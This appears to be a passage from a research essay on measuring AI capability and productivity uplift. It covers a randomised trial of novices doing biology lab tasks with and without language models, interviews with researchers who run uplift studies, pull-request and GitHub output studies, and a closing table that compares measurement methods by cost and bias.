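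This design doesn't require participants to give up AI or choose which tasks to submit. It can't measure how much AI helps compared with no AI, but a researcher who wants to track progress may not need that and could instead compare each new model with the last. If a later model proved 1.3 times as fast as Fable 5 on the same task, and Fable 5 was 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6, the later model would be about 2.3 times as fast as Opus 4.6. Errors would accumulate with each comparison, though, and the results would describe progress on only one task.

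The task also resembles a benchmark question, since the researchers chose it and can score it by completion time. An interviewer could ask participants whether they ever get such well-defined tasks at work, and what they did themselves during those 4.4 hours. If they mostly waited for test runs or read the model's explanations, the task might soon take hardly any of their time with a better model.

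### A trial with 153 novices

Trials outside software can take far longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five practical tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

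Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and its result can't rule out a moderate benefit. The group with language models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

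The models of the time already scored well on biology tests. One had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an account of the trial that METR (2026) published. Novices may not have known what to ask or which answers to distrust, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded a picture. A trial with novices can therefore miss much of what skilled users could do with the models.

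Questionnaires showed changes in opinion that the success rates could not. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with language models lowered their estimates of how much the models had helped them, while those without raised their estimates of how much the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. An interviewer could have asked which steps people needed to see on video, and whether a model's answer had been wrong or just hard to carry out by hand.

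The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants received some of them partway through. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. The METR account proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap.

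### What researchers say about running these trials

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, because published reports often leave out what went wrong. They interviewed each person once, in July or August 2025, and only one worked at an AI company. The studies discussed had a median of 110 participants.

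The interviewees described nine problems. Paskov and colleagues judged one of them, that the AI can change during the trial, to be truly new to language models. One researcher noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests though its name had not changed, and the earlier version was no longer available. The interviewees suggested that developers guarantee researchers access to a fixed version.

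Keeping AI away from the control group is also hard, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Researchers can block websites on the computers they provide, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. The biology trial blocked websites, but four of the 76 people in its internet group still said in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

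Trials are open to hype effects too, because participants know whether they have AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) is an extreme case, because all five participants were co-authors of the study. They tried to reproduce the computational results of 20 papers, and finished faster with an agent than without. They published detailed session logs so that outsiders could check for bias, but nobody had verified answers to check the reproductions against.

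Trials are also hard to repeat. One interviewee pointed out that when a reviewer asks about a newer model, researchers can rerun a benchmark, but a trial needs new participants. If the same people return six months later, they will have become better at using AI, just as experts do between waves of interviews. Another interviewee recommended studying companies' phased product releases, which stagger access at little extra cost.

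Some researchers would give up on measuring a single effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) piloted a trial protocol on volunteers and concluded that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, and that testing for statistical significance makes no sense. The METR developers' comments show how valuable such description can be. But without a control group, even a very detailed description can't show whether participants would have managed just as well alone, so it is better to have both.

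### Measuring what people produce

Researchers can count finished work before and after people adopt AI, which avoids asking anyone to give it up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review. The average more than doubled, from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

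AI was probably responsible for only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By their main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose about 12% as soon as developers adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

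The study by He and colleagues spans the releases of three Claude models, but it can't track capability well because its data couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice. The researchers tried to estimate how much output jumped after each release. As a check, they also looked for a jump in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found one as large as those after the releases. Output was already rising quickly as developers used AI more. In interviews, developers could have named tasks that an old model failed and its successor completed. If the developers had kept their instructions, the researchers could have tried both models again.

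A count of pull requests also doesn't show whether the code was worth writing. The changes became larger, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting up their work to meet the target. The share that colleagues later reversed didn't increase. But each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. An interviewer could ask reviewers what they had stopped reading, and ask developers which of the new features anyone used.

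Writing more code also doesn't necessarily produce more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of the study might have been using AI privately. The table gives the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

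| Output | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not. They attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI doesn't speed up as much, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) likewise found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that code review limited the gains from agents.

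A simplified version of the model in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* shows what this means for measuring capability. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by A while the human effort spent on turning it into a product stays the same. With the paper's estimate of how poorly code substitutes for that effort, the final output grows by a factor of

[θ/A³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3),

where θ is the percentage by which output would rise if there were 1% more code. Let θ be 0.5, an invented value. If AI multiplies the code by 2.8, output grows by a factor of 1.24. If AI could write an unlimited amount, output would still grow by only 1.26. Someone who tracked AI by counting releases would therefore see almost no further progress, however much better it became at writing code.

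An expert on the panel could report such progress as soon as she saw it, even if her company took a year to release anything. She might also know why the releases were late. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new apps attracted few users because the apps were poor or because people hadn't found them yet. Interviews with developers would help show whether the apps were poor, but researchers would have to ask customers whether they knew about them.

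Measured output is just as hard to interpret inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher there could achieve. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. If AI used twice as many lines for the same function, the eightfold rise in code would be only a fourfold rise in functionality. METR later examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of what METR had found most informative.

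Epoch AI uses AI models to estimate how long each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI, much as METR did with its staff's transcripts. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. This could mean that AI did a great deal of work that day or that the person merged several changes finished earlier, and the contributor would know which.

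### The methods side by side

The costs in the table come from particular studies and are only a rough guide. The interview fees are calculated by assuming that the panel of 40 is paid at the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's rate per survey, and the benchmark costs are METR's figures for two biology tests.

| Method | Question it answers | Main bias | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated interviews | What has AI completed to experts' standards in their own work? | Experts misremember, change their standards or never try a task | Two weeks of interviews per wave, and at least two waves for a trend | About $6,700 in fees per wave, plus staff time |
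| Usage logs | What did people ask AI to do, and how did it respond? | Untried tasks and other companies' products are missing | Continuous | Low for the company that owns the logs |
| Uplift studies | How much better or faster do people work with AI than without? | People refuse to work without AI or withhold tasks | From a day's work per person to more than a year | $1.9 million for the biology trial |
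| Measured output | How much more do people produce after adopting AI? | Practice, pressure and human bottlenecks affect the count | Months or years of records | Low once a company shares its data |
| Benchmarks | Can an AI system solve a fixed set of tasks? | Tasks that are hard to score are missing | Slow to build, quick to rerun | About $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build, much less to rerun |
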